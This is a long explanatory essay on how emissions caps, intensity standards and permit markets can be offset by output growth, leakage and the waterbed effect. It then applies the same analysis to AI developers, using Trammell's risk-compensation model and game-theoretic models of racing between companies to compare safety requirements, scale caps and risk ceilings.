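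The cap did not control where the pollution came down or ensure that 8.95 million tons was a sensible limit. Some people feared that trading would create "hot spots" around plants that bought many permits, though no significant ones appeared. The government had no credible estimates of the benefits at different levels, so it chose roughly the point at which further cuts would become much more expensive. It also wanted a cut big enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfil a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. Later studies put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of those benefits came from reducing fine particles that damage health, and hardly any from the lakes and forests that the law was meant to protect. By the late 1990s many experts thought a tighter limit was justified.

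### How a fuel standard can raise emissions

An intensity standard can raise total emissions even without any new invention. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) studied the low-carbon fuel standard, which limits average emissions per unit of energy across all the fuel a company sells. California's governor ordered one in 2007. A company can comply by selling less petrol or more of a cleaner fuel such as ethanol, and it usually profits most by doing some of both.

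Suppose a unit of petrol emits 1 tonne, a unit of ethanol emits 0.6 tonnes, and the government sets a standard of 0.9 tonnes per unit.

| | Petrol (units) | Ethanol (units) | Average emissions (tonnes per unit) | Total emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 90 | 10 | 0.96 | 96.0 |
| Mostly less petrol | 75 | 25 | 0.90 | 90.0 |
| Mostly more ethanol | 84 | 28 | 0.90 | 100.8 |

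Both lower rows meet the standard. In the last one, the company sells so much more ethanol that total emissions rise, even though the average unit of fuel is cleaner.

Prices determine which outcome occurs. Holland and colleagues show that, for each fuel, a competitive company sells up to the point where

**price = cost of producing one more unit + λ × (the fuel's emissions per unit − the standard)**

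Here *λ* is what the company would pay for permission to emit one more tonne. If *λ* is $100, petrol carries an implicit tax of $10 a unit and ethanol receives an implicit subsidy of $30. This is equivalent to a carbon tax of $100 a tonne combined with a subsidy of $90 per unit of energy from either fuel. The $90 is the output subsidy that Sue Wing and colleagues describe. A cap on total emissions imposes the carbon tax without this subsidy.

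Emissions rise if the subsidy adds a lot of ethanol while the tax removes only a little petrol. This can happen when ethanol supply and demand respond much more strongly to price than petrol supply and demand do. It can also happen when the standard is lax, because the subsidy is then large compared with the tax. In either case, total energy use must also rise.

These are possibilities, but the simulations in the same article suggest that a real standard for petrol and ethanol is unlikely to raise emissions. Under one set of assumptions, a 10% cut in intensity lowers emissions by 45%. The stronger objection is the cost. Holland and colleagues estimate that a 10% cut would cost between $307 and $2,272 for each tonne of emissions avoided. They estimate that the same reduction would cost $60 to $868 a tonne if the standard measured a company's emissions against its past energy output, so that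 selling more fuel earned no extra right to emit.

Emissions may rise under the standard because of the way it rewards output. Holland and colleagues point out that this is not a rebound effect in the economists' sense. Motorists don't pay directly for the carbon they emit, so a lower-carbon fuel doesn't by itself make driving cheaper.

The same algebra applies to any rule that limits a rate in order to change a total. In South Africa, the share of pupils who passed their final school exams rose after 1997, but the number who passed fell slightly. Edward Fiske and Helen Ladd attribute this partly to political pressure on schools to raise their pass rates, which a school can do by entering fewer weak pupils. Likewise, an AI developer with a limit on harmful answers per million requests could comply by serving millions more harmless requests, without preventing any harmful answers.

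### China's carbon market

China's carbon market, launched in 2021 and the largest in the world, also rewards output. According to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, the government sets a benchmark for each industry and issues permits per unit of output. Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A power station that emits 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour and generates 1,000 megawatt-hours receives 800 permits and needs 700, so it can sell 100. If it generates 2,000 megawatt-hours, it can sell 200. The total number of permits in the market therefore grows with production.

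This design is common. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments, counts 41 emissions trading systems in operation. About half are intensity-based, according to its *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), and these cover around 75% of the emissions under all trading systems, largely because China's system is so big. Intensity-based systems are popular in emerging economies where industry is growing fast.

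In August 2025 China's leadership announced that it would move to absolute caps. According to ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope*, caps will apply to sectors with relatively stable emissions from as early as 2027, and firms in those sectors will no longer automatically receive more permits when they produce more. Xia Yingxian, who heads the environment ministry's climate department, says in People's Daily's *中国カーボン市場で初めての国務院文書* that the government will set the total in advance and divide it among firms. Firms under a cap can comply by cutting production, as S&P Global (2025) notes. This option is new, because under a benchmark a firm that produces less also receives fewer permits.

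The switch had not happened by the autumn of 2026. At a briefing on 21 October, vice-minister Li Gao still listed caps for stable sectors among the next steps. By his figures, the market covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or more than 65% of China's emissions (蒋 and 李, *全国碳排放交易量累计突破10亿吨大关*, 2026). The ministry plans to add petrochemicals, chemicals and other industries by 2027. On 6 November it published the list of 3,746 firms that the market will cover in 2027. Of these, 2,500 generate power and the rest make steel, cement or aluminium (每日经济新闻, *全国碳市场2027年度重点排放单位名录公布 共纳入3746家*, 2026).

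Starting with stable sectors makes the change easier, since firms there can stay within a fixed total. It also makes the change less valuable, because a cap improves most on an intensity standard where output is growing, and the growing sectors will keep their benchmarks for longer.

China's other climate targets are still intensity targets. *China to cut CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by 17% by 2030* (Mo and Wu, 2026) reports that the government wants firms in the carbon market to emit about 3% less per unit of product in 2030 than in 2025. If output grows by more than about 3.1% over those five years, their total emissions will rise even if they meet the target. National emissions would also rise under the goal of a 17% cut per unit of GDP if the economy grew faster than about 3.8% a year.

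Even a good target depends on a stable definition of what it counts. In a report covered by The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics 'erased half' of emissions growth*, Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air argues that China has changed how it calculates national carbon intensity. The old figures implied that emissions rose by 14% between 2020 and 2025, and the new ones imply 7%. His team had to reconstruct the method from GDP and fuel data because the government doesn't publish it in detail. The dispute concerns the national figures, not the carbon market's benchmarks, but a government could also loosen an absolute cap by changing how it counts emissions.

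### A binding cap is also a floor

If households served by the power stations with 70 permits decide to use less electricity for the sake of the climate, enough to avoid 10 tonnes of emissions, the result is the same as with the better boiler. Demand for permits falls, the price drops from $60 to $40, and the stations stop making 10 tonnes' worth of other cuts. As long as the cap binds, voluntary cuts beneath it don't lower the total. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed makes the other side rise.

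The effect matters a lot in the European Union, where one carbon market covers the power stations and heavy industry of all the member states. If Germany closes a coal plant that would have emitted 5 million tonnes a year, the owner no longer needs 5 million permits, and a Polish power station or a Spanish cement works can use them. Germany's emissions fall, but Europe's total stays the same. To lower that total, somebody has to take the permits out of use. The German government could cancel 5 million permits that it would otherwise have auctioned, or a charity could buy permits and never use them.

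The EU has since weakened the waterbed effect, mostly as a by-product of dealing with a large surplus of unused permits. Its Market Stability Reserve withholds permits from auction while the surplus is above a threshold, with 24% of the surplus withheld each year. Under a 2018 reform, the EU also cancels permits in the reserve above a certain number. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) explains that a cut in emissions can now lead the EU to cancel some of the permits the cut frees.

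Suppose a plant closure adds 100 permits to the surplus and nobody uses them for several years. In the first year the reserve takes in 24 of them, leaving 76 in the market. Each year after that, it takes in 24% of those that remain. It has taken in about 56 after three years and about 75 after five, and the EU may cancel most of the permits it takes in.

Perino's "temporarily" matters because the reserve stops taking in permits once the surplus drops below the threshold, and the waterbed then works as before. Closing a coal plant well before that point therefore lowers total emissions by more than closing it shortly before. Nobody knows in advance when that point will come, since it depends on energy prices, recessions and other climate policies. Announcing future closures can even raise total emissions. If firms learn that many coal plants will close in ten years, they expect permits to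 be cheap by then and save fewer of them now. The surplus shrinks, the reserve takes in less, and the EU cancels fewer permits.

The economists Bruninx and Ovaere argue that some waterbed effect will remain as long as the reserve responds to the number of permits in circulation. They point to an alternative rule, under which the government would issue fewer permits whenever the permit price fell. A voluntary cut would then reduce the supply of permits as well as the demand for them.

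Voluntary cuts under an ordinary cap may still help indirectly, because they make permits cheaper and a government may find it easier to tighten a cap that costs firms little. But a household that installs solar panels can't count on that later political decision. A binding, tradable scale cap on AI would have the same drawback. A developer that chose to use less than its share of computing power would leave more for its competitors, unless someone retired the unused permits.

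### Emissions outside the cap

The 41 trading systems that ICAP counts cover 26% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so a capped activity has many places to move where these caps don't apply. Suppose a cap makes steelmakers in one country cut their emissions by 30 tonnes, partly by producing less. Foreign steelmakers outside the cap take some of their customers and emit 12 tonnes more. Leakage is then 40%, and world emissions fall by 18 tonnes.

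Some researchers conclude that caps should be global. Kelly considers this the best arrangement in theory but doubts that states with competing interests will agree to it. Early attempts to link the existing European, Californian and Quebec markets also suggested that a system run by more than one government can be unstable and hard to manage.

The EU has tried to stop leakage by giving free permits to industries that might otherwise lose business to foreign competitors. It has also begun to put a carbon price on some imports through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Both measures leave the cap unchanged and are meant to ensure that firms under it meet the limit by emitting less rather than by losing customers to dirtier producers elsewhere.

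Polluters can also get around a limit without moving their factories. In the 1970s, American air-quality standards limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air around a power station. To comply, utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The gas then drifted tens or hundreds of miles and came down as acid rain. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, these standards had largely caused the acid rain that Congress set out to reduce in 1990.

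### Caps that do not bind

Kelly finds that existing caps tend to be lenient because governments want to spare industries that pollute heavily but matter to the economy and to politicians. An intensity standard can also be too lenient. In China's first compliance period, from 2019 to 2021, firms received permits for 9.01 billion tonnes and emitted 8.68 billion, according to LSEG's *China ETS supply demand and price forecast 2026*. As a group, they could have complied without cutting emissions.

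A cap that will never bind has no waterbed effect, so a voluntary cut beneath it lowers total emissions. Such a cap should have a low permit price, but it is harder to recognise by price when firms can bank permits for later use. If firms expect permits to be scarce in a few years, they will pay for them now even though this year's emissions are below the cap. A voluntary cut then frees permits that somebody will use later. A high price shows that firms expect scarcity, but they may be wrong.

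### Price ceilings

A tight cap has the opposite problem, because the permit price can rise until voters and industry turn against the cap. Holland and colleagues mention a Californian market for local air pollutants that almost collapsed during the state's electricity crisis, when critics blamed its rigid limits for high power prices.

To prevent this, a government can promise to sell extra permits at a fixed price to anyone who wants them. Suppose it sets that price at $50 in the power station example. The stations avoid only the 25 tonnes that cost $50 or less each to avoid, so before the new boiler arrives they emit 75 tonnes instead of 70. If the boiler leads people to use 20% more electricity, emissions before other cuts rise to 108 tonnes. The stations still avoid 25, so they emit 83. Once the permit price reaches this fixed price, the cap works like a tax, and a rebound raises total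 emissions again.

The government can avoid some of this by taking the extra permits from a reserve it set aside under the cap, or by issuing fewer permits in later years. The long-run total of permits then stays the same, as long as the reserve doesn't run out and the later government keeps the promise to issue fewer.

### Political revision

The sulphur dioxide cap shows how a limit can become irrelevant while still in law. Congress had set the cap at 8.95 million tons by statute, and the EPA had no power to change it. When the health effects of fine particles became clear, President George W. Bush proposed a much lower cap, but his bill failed in March 2005. The EPA then issued its own rule, which aimed to cut emissions to 70% below their 2003 level. Permit prices, which had been rising since 2004, passed $1,200 a ton that year.

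Several states and utilities sued. In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck the rule down, ruling that the Clean Air Act makes each state responsible for the pollution it sends to its neighbours, and that unlimited trading between states ignored this. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. The EPA's replacement set separate limits for each state and allowed little trading between them, so power stations had almost no use for the national permits, which sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction. Air quality did not suffer, because emissions had already dropped to 5.1 million tons by 2010, far below the cap. But utilities that had cut early and banked their permits were left with nearly worthless permits, which gives other firms less reason to cut early.

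Europe may loosen its carbon cap relative to its earlier plans. Oeko-Institut's *Out of balance* examines a proposal of 17 July 2026 to change the path of the cap after 2030, the reserve, the rules on free permits and the use of international credits. The European Commission points to higher energy prices and the damage they do to European industry. Under the existing rules, the EU would stop issuing new permits around 2039. Triodos' *Clean tech investment at risk in Europe*, a critical article by a bank, calculates that under the proposal the EU would keep issuing them until roughly 2046 to 2048, because the cap would fall by only 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% a year from 2036.

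The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree, so the cap may end up tighter than the Commission proposes. Firms can't wait for the outcome, though, because a steelworks they build now may run for decades, and the return on a cleaner one depends on how scarce permits will be in 2040. Francesco Lombardi Stocchetti of the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, similarly warns in Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* that the EU will lose credibility with investors if it delays the end of free permits.

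## A model of a developer who trades safety for scale

In *Notes on risk compensation* (May 2024), Philip Trammell uses a small mathematical model to work out how much added safety an AI developer cancels by increasing its scale. In the model, a single developer chooses its scale after others have done the safety work. A larger scale brings the developer more benefit and a higher chance of catastrophe.

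### The developer's choice

Let *S* be the amount of safety work and *C* the scale of the AI system, which here covers its capability and how widely people use it. Once the developer deploys the system, it either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe is

**survival = e^(−C/S)**

With a scale of 1 and safety work of 2, the probability of survival is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Doubling the scale lowers it to 37%. Doubling the safety work as well brings it back to 61%, because the probability depends only on the ratio of scale to safety work.

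The developer's payoff is *C* + *k* if the system is safe and zero if it causes a catastrophe. Here *k* is the value the developer puts on life without AI, compared with catastrophe. Trammell measures scale by its value to the developer, so one unit of *C* is any increase in capability or use that adds one unit to the payoff. He sets *C* = 0 at the largest scale that carries no risk, so a developer at *C* = 0 may still sell useful products.

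The developer maximises

**expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)**

For each small unit of extra scale, the payoff after survival grows by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*), and the probability of survival shrinks by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer keeps expanding while the proportional gain exceeds the proportional loss, and stops when they are equal. That happens when *C* + *k* = *S*, which gives

**C = S − k**

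**survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))**

These formulas hold when *S* is greater than *k*. With less safety work, even the first increase in scale would do the developer more harm than good, so the developer keeps scale at zero and survival is certain.

Suppose *k* is 1, so that the developer values life without AI, relative to catastrophe, as much as one unit of scale.

| Safety work S | Scale C | Scale ÷ safety work | Survival |
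|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 41% |

Every increase in safety work makes catastrophe more likely. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of scale reduces the probability of survival by half as much as before, in proportional terms. The developer therefore expands until *C* + 1 has doubled from 2 to 4. This triples *C* from 1 to 3, which more than offsets the extra safety. As safety work increases without limit, the probability of survival falls towards 37%.

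The value of *k* decides whether safety work helps:

| Safety work S | Survival if k = −1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 33% | 37% | 41% |

A developer with *k* = 0 thinks life without AI is no better than catastrophe. It sets its scale equal to *S*, which fully offsets safety work and keeps the chance of survival at 37%. Safety work raises that chance only if *k* is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI even worse than catastrophe. Such a developer is also the most reckless of the three at every level of safety work. Trammell thinks a positive *k* is most plausible, and in that case safety work lowers the chance of survival.

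In the terms of the driving example, this developer's elasticity is *S* ÷ (*S* − *k*), which is above 1 for any positive *k*. Measured elasticities for driving are below 0.5. The model therefore assumes a much stronger response than economists find among motorists, and that assumption needs justification.

With *k* = 1, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 to 4.1 as safety work goes from 2 to 4 to 10, even though catastrophe becomes more likely. Economists count extra driving as a benefit for a similar reason. But if someone gained as much from scale as the developer and valued life without AI at 20 instead of 1, their expected payoff would fall from 12.7 to 10.9 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4. The developer's decision exposes that person to a risk they would not have chosen.

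### Safety work as a cut in the price of scale

Trammell explains the backfire with an analogy to carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots pays for better ways to grow them, so carrots become cheaper and people buy more. They may also buy more potatoes if they like to eat the two together, or fewer if they eat carrots instead.

In the same way, the developer must give up some survival to get more scale, or some scale to get more survival. Doubling *S* lets it have twice the scale at the same probability of survival, which is like halving the price of scale. On this view, safety work subsidises scale, which is the wrong thing to subsidise for somebody who wants more survival.

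With *k* = 0, the expected payoff is the probability of survival times scale. A shopper with preferences of that form spends a fixed share of her budget on each vegetable, so she buys the same number of potatoes whatever carrots cost. Similarly, the developer accepts the same total risk however much risk each unit of scale adds. With a positive *k*, survival is worth having even at zero scale, which makes survival and scale closer substitutes. When each unit of scale adds a lot of risk, the developer holds back and keeps most of its chance of survival. When each unit adds less risk, the developer scales up so much that its chance of survival falls.

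Early aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The exact formula for survival affects the size of these results but not their direction. The direction holds whenever more safety work lets the developer multiply its scale by some number and keep the same probability of survival, whatever scale it started from. In a reply to a reader, Trammell tries 1 − *C*²/*S* instead, and finds that survival with *k* = 0 stays fixed at two-thirds. With *k* = 1, the risk of catastrophe is 15% when *S* is 2, 19% when it is 4 and 23% when it is 10. Safety work still backfires, but much less than in the first table, so that table's percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

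Some safety work doesn't encourage the developer to scale up in this way, because it protects small systems and does little for large ones. Suppose *S* is 4 and *k* is 1, so that the developer chooses a scale of 3 and survival is 47%. Researchers find a technique that raises *S* to 10, but only for systems up to a scale of 2. The developer then does best by cutting its scale to 2, where survival is 82%. If the technique had worked at every scale, the developer would have gone to 9 and survival would have dropped to 41%. Considering only risk compensation, Trammell therefore recommends work on the moderately capable systems that companies are about to release anyway. He adds that there are other reasons to make the most capable systems safer.

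### Three rules for the same developer

Trammell does not use his model to compare regulations, though he suggests pushing for a policy that raises *S* and caps *C*. The comparison below extends his model and is not a result from his post. It keeps *k* at 1 and applies three rules to the same developer:

- A safeguard requirement raises *S* and leaves the developer free to choose its scale.
- A scale cap holds *C* at no more than 1.
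- A risk ceiling holds the probability of catastrophe at no more than 10%. Survival must then be at least 0.9, so *C* can be no more than 0.105 times *S*.

| Safety work S | Safeguard requirement alone: scale | Safeguard requirement alone: risk | Scale cap of 1: risk | Risk ceiling of 10%: permitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 22% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 9.5% | 1.05 |
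| 20 | 19 | 61% | 4.9% | 2.11 |

Required safety work on its own raises the risk. The scale cap makes no difference when *S* is 2, since the developer would choose a scale of 1 anyway. As *S* rises further, each improvement in safety lowers the risk, because the developer can't respond by expanding. Under the risk ceiling, the risk stays at 10% and the developer uses every improvement to expand, so the permitted scale grows fivefold when *S* goes from 2 to 10.

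A risk ceiling therefore stops risk from rising but never brings it below the ceiling, whereas under a scale cap, safety gains lower risk. The ceiling works like the 70 permits, under which the power stations still emitted 70 tonnes after the better boiler arrived.

Which limit is safer depends on *S*. When *S* is 2, the scale cap allows a 39% risk of catastrophe and the ceiling allows 10%. They permit the same scale when *S* is about 9.5, and above that the scale cap is stricter. A regulator could impose both, so that the ceiling would limit the risk while safety techniques are poor and the scale cap would stop the developer from using later improvements to scale up. But the developer would also forgo benefits. With safety work of 20, it could have doubled its scale and still kept the risk at 10%.

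The limits also differ in how much they reward safety work. In the model someone else does that work, but a real developer pays for much of its own. If *S* rises from 10 to 20, the developer's expected payoff grows by 0.95 under the risk ceiling and by only 0.09 under the scale cap, because only the risk ceiling lets it expand as *S* rises. When *S* is low, the scale cap gives the larger reward because the risk to the developer itself is still large. A rise from 2 to 4 adds 0.34 under the scale cap and 0.19 under the risk ceiling. Once systems are fairly safe, a developer under a scale cap has little reason of its own to make them safer, so the regulator would also need a safeguard requirement.

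*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a similar contrast in a model that runs over time. A company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and nobody knows in advance how productive the safety research will be. If a regulator fixes how the company divides its computing power, the dates at which it reaches each level of capability are also fixed, and the risk depends on how well the safety research goes. If the regulator instead caps the monthly risk, the danger is limited, but the length of the delay becomes uncertain.

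The delay can be long. Gan builds a scenario on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which unrestricted development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of roughly 5% a month allows, so the company would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, so it needs at least 17 months before it can run the final system.

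Suppose the regulator has also promised that development will finish at most 12 months late, to keep a foreign rival from catching up. Development then has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. These numbers come from the forecasters' judgements, not from measurements. But the problem is more general, because a firm under a strict risk ceiling has to wait until safety research succeeds, which may take longer than governments will accept.

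### When there is nothing more to gain from scale

The developer in the model can always profit from more scale. Real developers face costs and limited demand, so at any given time there is a limit to how far they would scale, even if AI were perfectly safe.

Suppose that limit is 3, with *k* still at 1. As before, survival falls from 61% to 47% as safety work rises from 2 to 4. The developer then reaches its limit, and further safety work raises survival, to 61% when *S* is 6, 74% when it is 10 and 90% when it is 30. Survival therefore follows a U shape as safety work increases, which Trammell expects to be typical when *k* is positive.

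He thinks aviation has passed the bottom of the U. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Passengers would gain little from reckless flying, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video. NASCAR racers have much more to gain from taking risks, because a little extra speed can win the race, and risk compensation seems especially strong among them.

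Heroin is his most extreme example. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but people use it much less, presumably because it is so dangerous. If it became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it would then cause more deaths than alcohol does today.

Below the limit, the developer turns each unit of safety work into a unit of scale, and at the limit it suddenly stops doing so. Trammell finds this abrupt change implausible and expects some small offset to remain however safe a system becomes. He wouldn't expect planes that are 1% safer to make pilots 1% more careless, but pilots might become slightly more careless.

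One reader of the post used the same limit to question whether risk compensation matters for AI. Risk compensation requires what the reader called "meaningful restraint", which means developers are holding back a lot because they are worried about safety. The reader saw no such restraint and thought there might never be any. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go faster, so none of the added safety is offset.

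The logic of this reply is sound even if AI is unsafe. In the example with a limit of 3, a developer with safety work of 4 is already at its limit, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. By this logic, safety work looks most valuable where developers are least careful.

The reader did see one way safety work today could do harm. If developers become much more cautious in future, earlier safety research may leave them less worried, and so less restrained, than they would otherwise be. But the reader argued that the greatest danger in that future would come from the developer who most underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. Much of today's technical research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely.

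Trammell largely agreed about the present, and guessed that developers were not showing much restraint. He expected this to change if companies came close to building systems that could bring enormous benefits but also pose large risks. A developer would then have a strong reason to hold back, and a lot to gain from any safety work that allowed it to go further. Much has happened in the industry since that exchange in 2024, and whether developers now hold back is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

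### Delays and mistaken beliefs

In the model, outsiders finish their safety work before the developer picks its scale, which is the order most favourable to risk compensation. If the developer picked first and couldn't change its scale later, further safety work would make the system safer. At a scale of 1, increasing *S* from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%.

Real developers take time to adjust to a safety improvement, and until they do, the risk is lower than it was before. This is one of Trammell's reasons for thinking that safety work usually achieves something and that risk compensation is usually probably only partial. The delay also makes compensation hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a new safety technique may have stopped looking too early. A delay helps less against an irreversible catastrophe than against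 car accidents. The lives saved by a year of safer driving stay saved even if drivers later take more risks, whereas a year of lower AI risk helps only if the following years are not correspondingly worse.

A developer may also respond to outside safety work by doing less of its own. Trammell calls this crowding out, and leaves it out of his main model because it differs from risk compensation, in which the developer increases scale. Another forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, describes how crowding out could happen. AI companies fund safety research because it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. They spend on it until another dollar would earn them as much in capability research. Outsiders who do the same kind of work may therefore add little to the total. According to the post, policy advocacy and ambitious safety research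 that companies would not otherwise fund are likely to achieve more. Crowding out and risk compensation can occur together, but a developer that isn't increasing its scale may still be offsetting part of what outsiders achieve by doing less safety work itself.

The model also assumes the developer knows the true risk. Many people who work on AI safety think the large companies underestimate it. Suppose the developer believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has. With *k* = 1, it then chooses a scale of 2*S* − 1. Survival is 22% when *S* is 2, 17% when it is 4 and 15% when it is 10. The developer takes much more risk than it means to, but as before, more safety work lowers the chance of survival.

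Risk compensation depends more on whether the developer misjudges the effect of *additional* safety work. If the developer acts as though safety grew with the square of *S*, then raising *S* from 2 to 4 leads it to increase its scale from 3 to 15, and the chance of survival falls from 22% to 2%. If it acts as though safety grew only with the square root of *S*, then raising *S* from 4 to 9 leads it to increase its scale from 1 to 2, and the chance of survival rises slightly, from 78% to 80%. Trammell therefore prefers safety work that is more effective than people believe. He also suggests telling developers about risks they have missed, for instance by testing models for dangerous capabilities. Such testing leaves *S* unchanged and gives the developer a reason to choose a smaller scale.

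### What competition changes

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals. Competition would give it another reason to expand, because a developer that increases its scale can take customers or the lead from a rival.

A small change to the model shows how strong this effect can be. Two developers compete for a prize worth 2 units, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined scale. Scale has no value beyond improving the odds of winning. Each developer values surviving without the prize 1 unit more than catastrophe, and the probability of survival is e^(−combined scale/*S*).

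When both developers have a scale of *C*, a small expansion by one raises its expected payoff given survival at a proportional rate of 1/(4*C*), because it becomes more likely to win, but lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. Both therefore stop expanding at a scale of *S*/4, where the two rates are equal. Their combined scale is always *S*/2, so the chance of survival is 61% whether *S* is 2, 4 or 10. Competition offsets all of the safety work, although a developer without a rival could have won the prize at almost no scale and with almost no risk.

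A scale cap would also affect these two developers differently from the developer without rivals. With *S* at 10, each of the two chooses a scale of 2.5 and expects a payoff of 1.2. If a cap held each of them to 0.5, they would still have equal chances of winning, the chance of survival would be 90%, and each could expect 1.8. But neither gains by cutting its scale while the other stays at 2.5. For the developer without rivals, a cap of 1 at the same level of safety work would reduce the expected payoff from 4.1 to 1.8. Companies that race mainly to beat one another may therefore welcome a cap that applies to all of them, while a company that profits from scale itself has reason to resist one.

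Economists and political scientists have studied richer versions of this race since Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice* in 2016. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their result that a high value on arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also cites Bueno de Mesquita and others, who find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of those resources go into speed.

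*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore how competition between companies changes the effect of a safety breakthrough. Each company can accept more risk in return for a better system. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets companies raise performance without adding risk. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, reports in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* that competition can erode the whole benefit. Companies that ignore safety may already be at a performance boundary, where further improvement is too expensive to be practical. In that case safety work always reduces risk, as the reader of Trammell's post argued. When companies are somewhat careful, a small safety advance may not reduce risk, but one large enough to take them to the boundary does.

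In this model, a safety breakthrough can raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers that very unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires a particular formula for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's simplest case also assumes that safety work helps at every scale. Backfire in both models therefore depends heavily on whether a technique that protects today's systems will protect much more powerful ones. If it won't, the developer has less reason to expand. If safety work helps researchers push back the performance boundary, some risk compensation returns even for companies that had reached it.

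Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each developer computing power to divide between safety and performance:

**performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β**

**safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ**

Here safety is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly results grow with computing power. The key parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everybody.

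If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.5, safety improves by 19%. With *θ* at 1.5, it falls by 16%, even though safety spending has doubled. If developers keep dividing computing power in the same proportions, growth in computing power makes systems less safe whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. That is also the condition under which more expensive computing power makes identical competitors safer.

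The gap between competitors also matters. When safety becomes much harder at high performance, close rivals cut corners to keep up with each other. Subsidising the more productive developer is then less harmful than subsidising its weaker competitor, because a clear lead lets the leader spend more on safety. When safety and performance hardly conflict, helping the weaker developer can be better, since it no longer has to cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up. This result depends on the prize being fixed, since a leader that wanted advanced AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance, much as Trammell's developer does without any rival. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims about the model by computer, at many combinations of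 parameter values, but did not prove them mathematically.

Competition can encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to other businesses, which have to pay when something goes wrong. These businesses will pay more for a safer system, so the supplier has a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally makes it invest more. This incentive applies to failures that cost the customers money, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

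Faster progress on safety can also lead competitors to take *less* risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose how fast to develop, at a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is beyond the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold.

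Suppose the danger beyond the threshold is constant, at a rate *λ*. Let *α* now be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course on its own, and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.
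- In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when the safety speed is 0.5. At a danger of 0.3, the firms race. If the safety speed rises to 0.9, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace themselves at the same danger. They can develop at nine-tenths of full speed without any risk, so they gain very little by racing.

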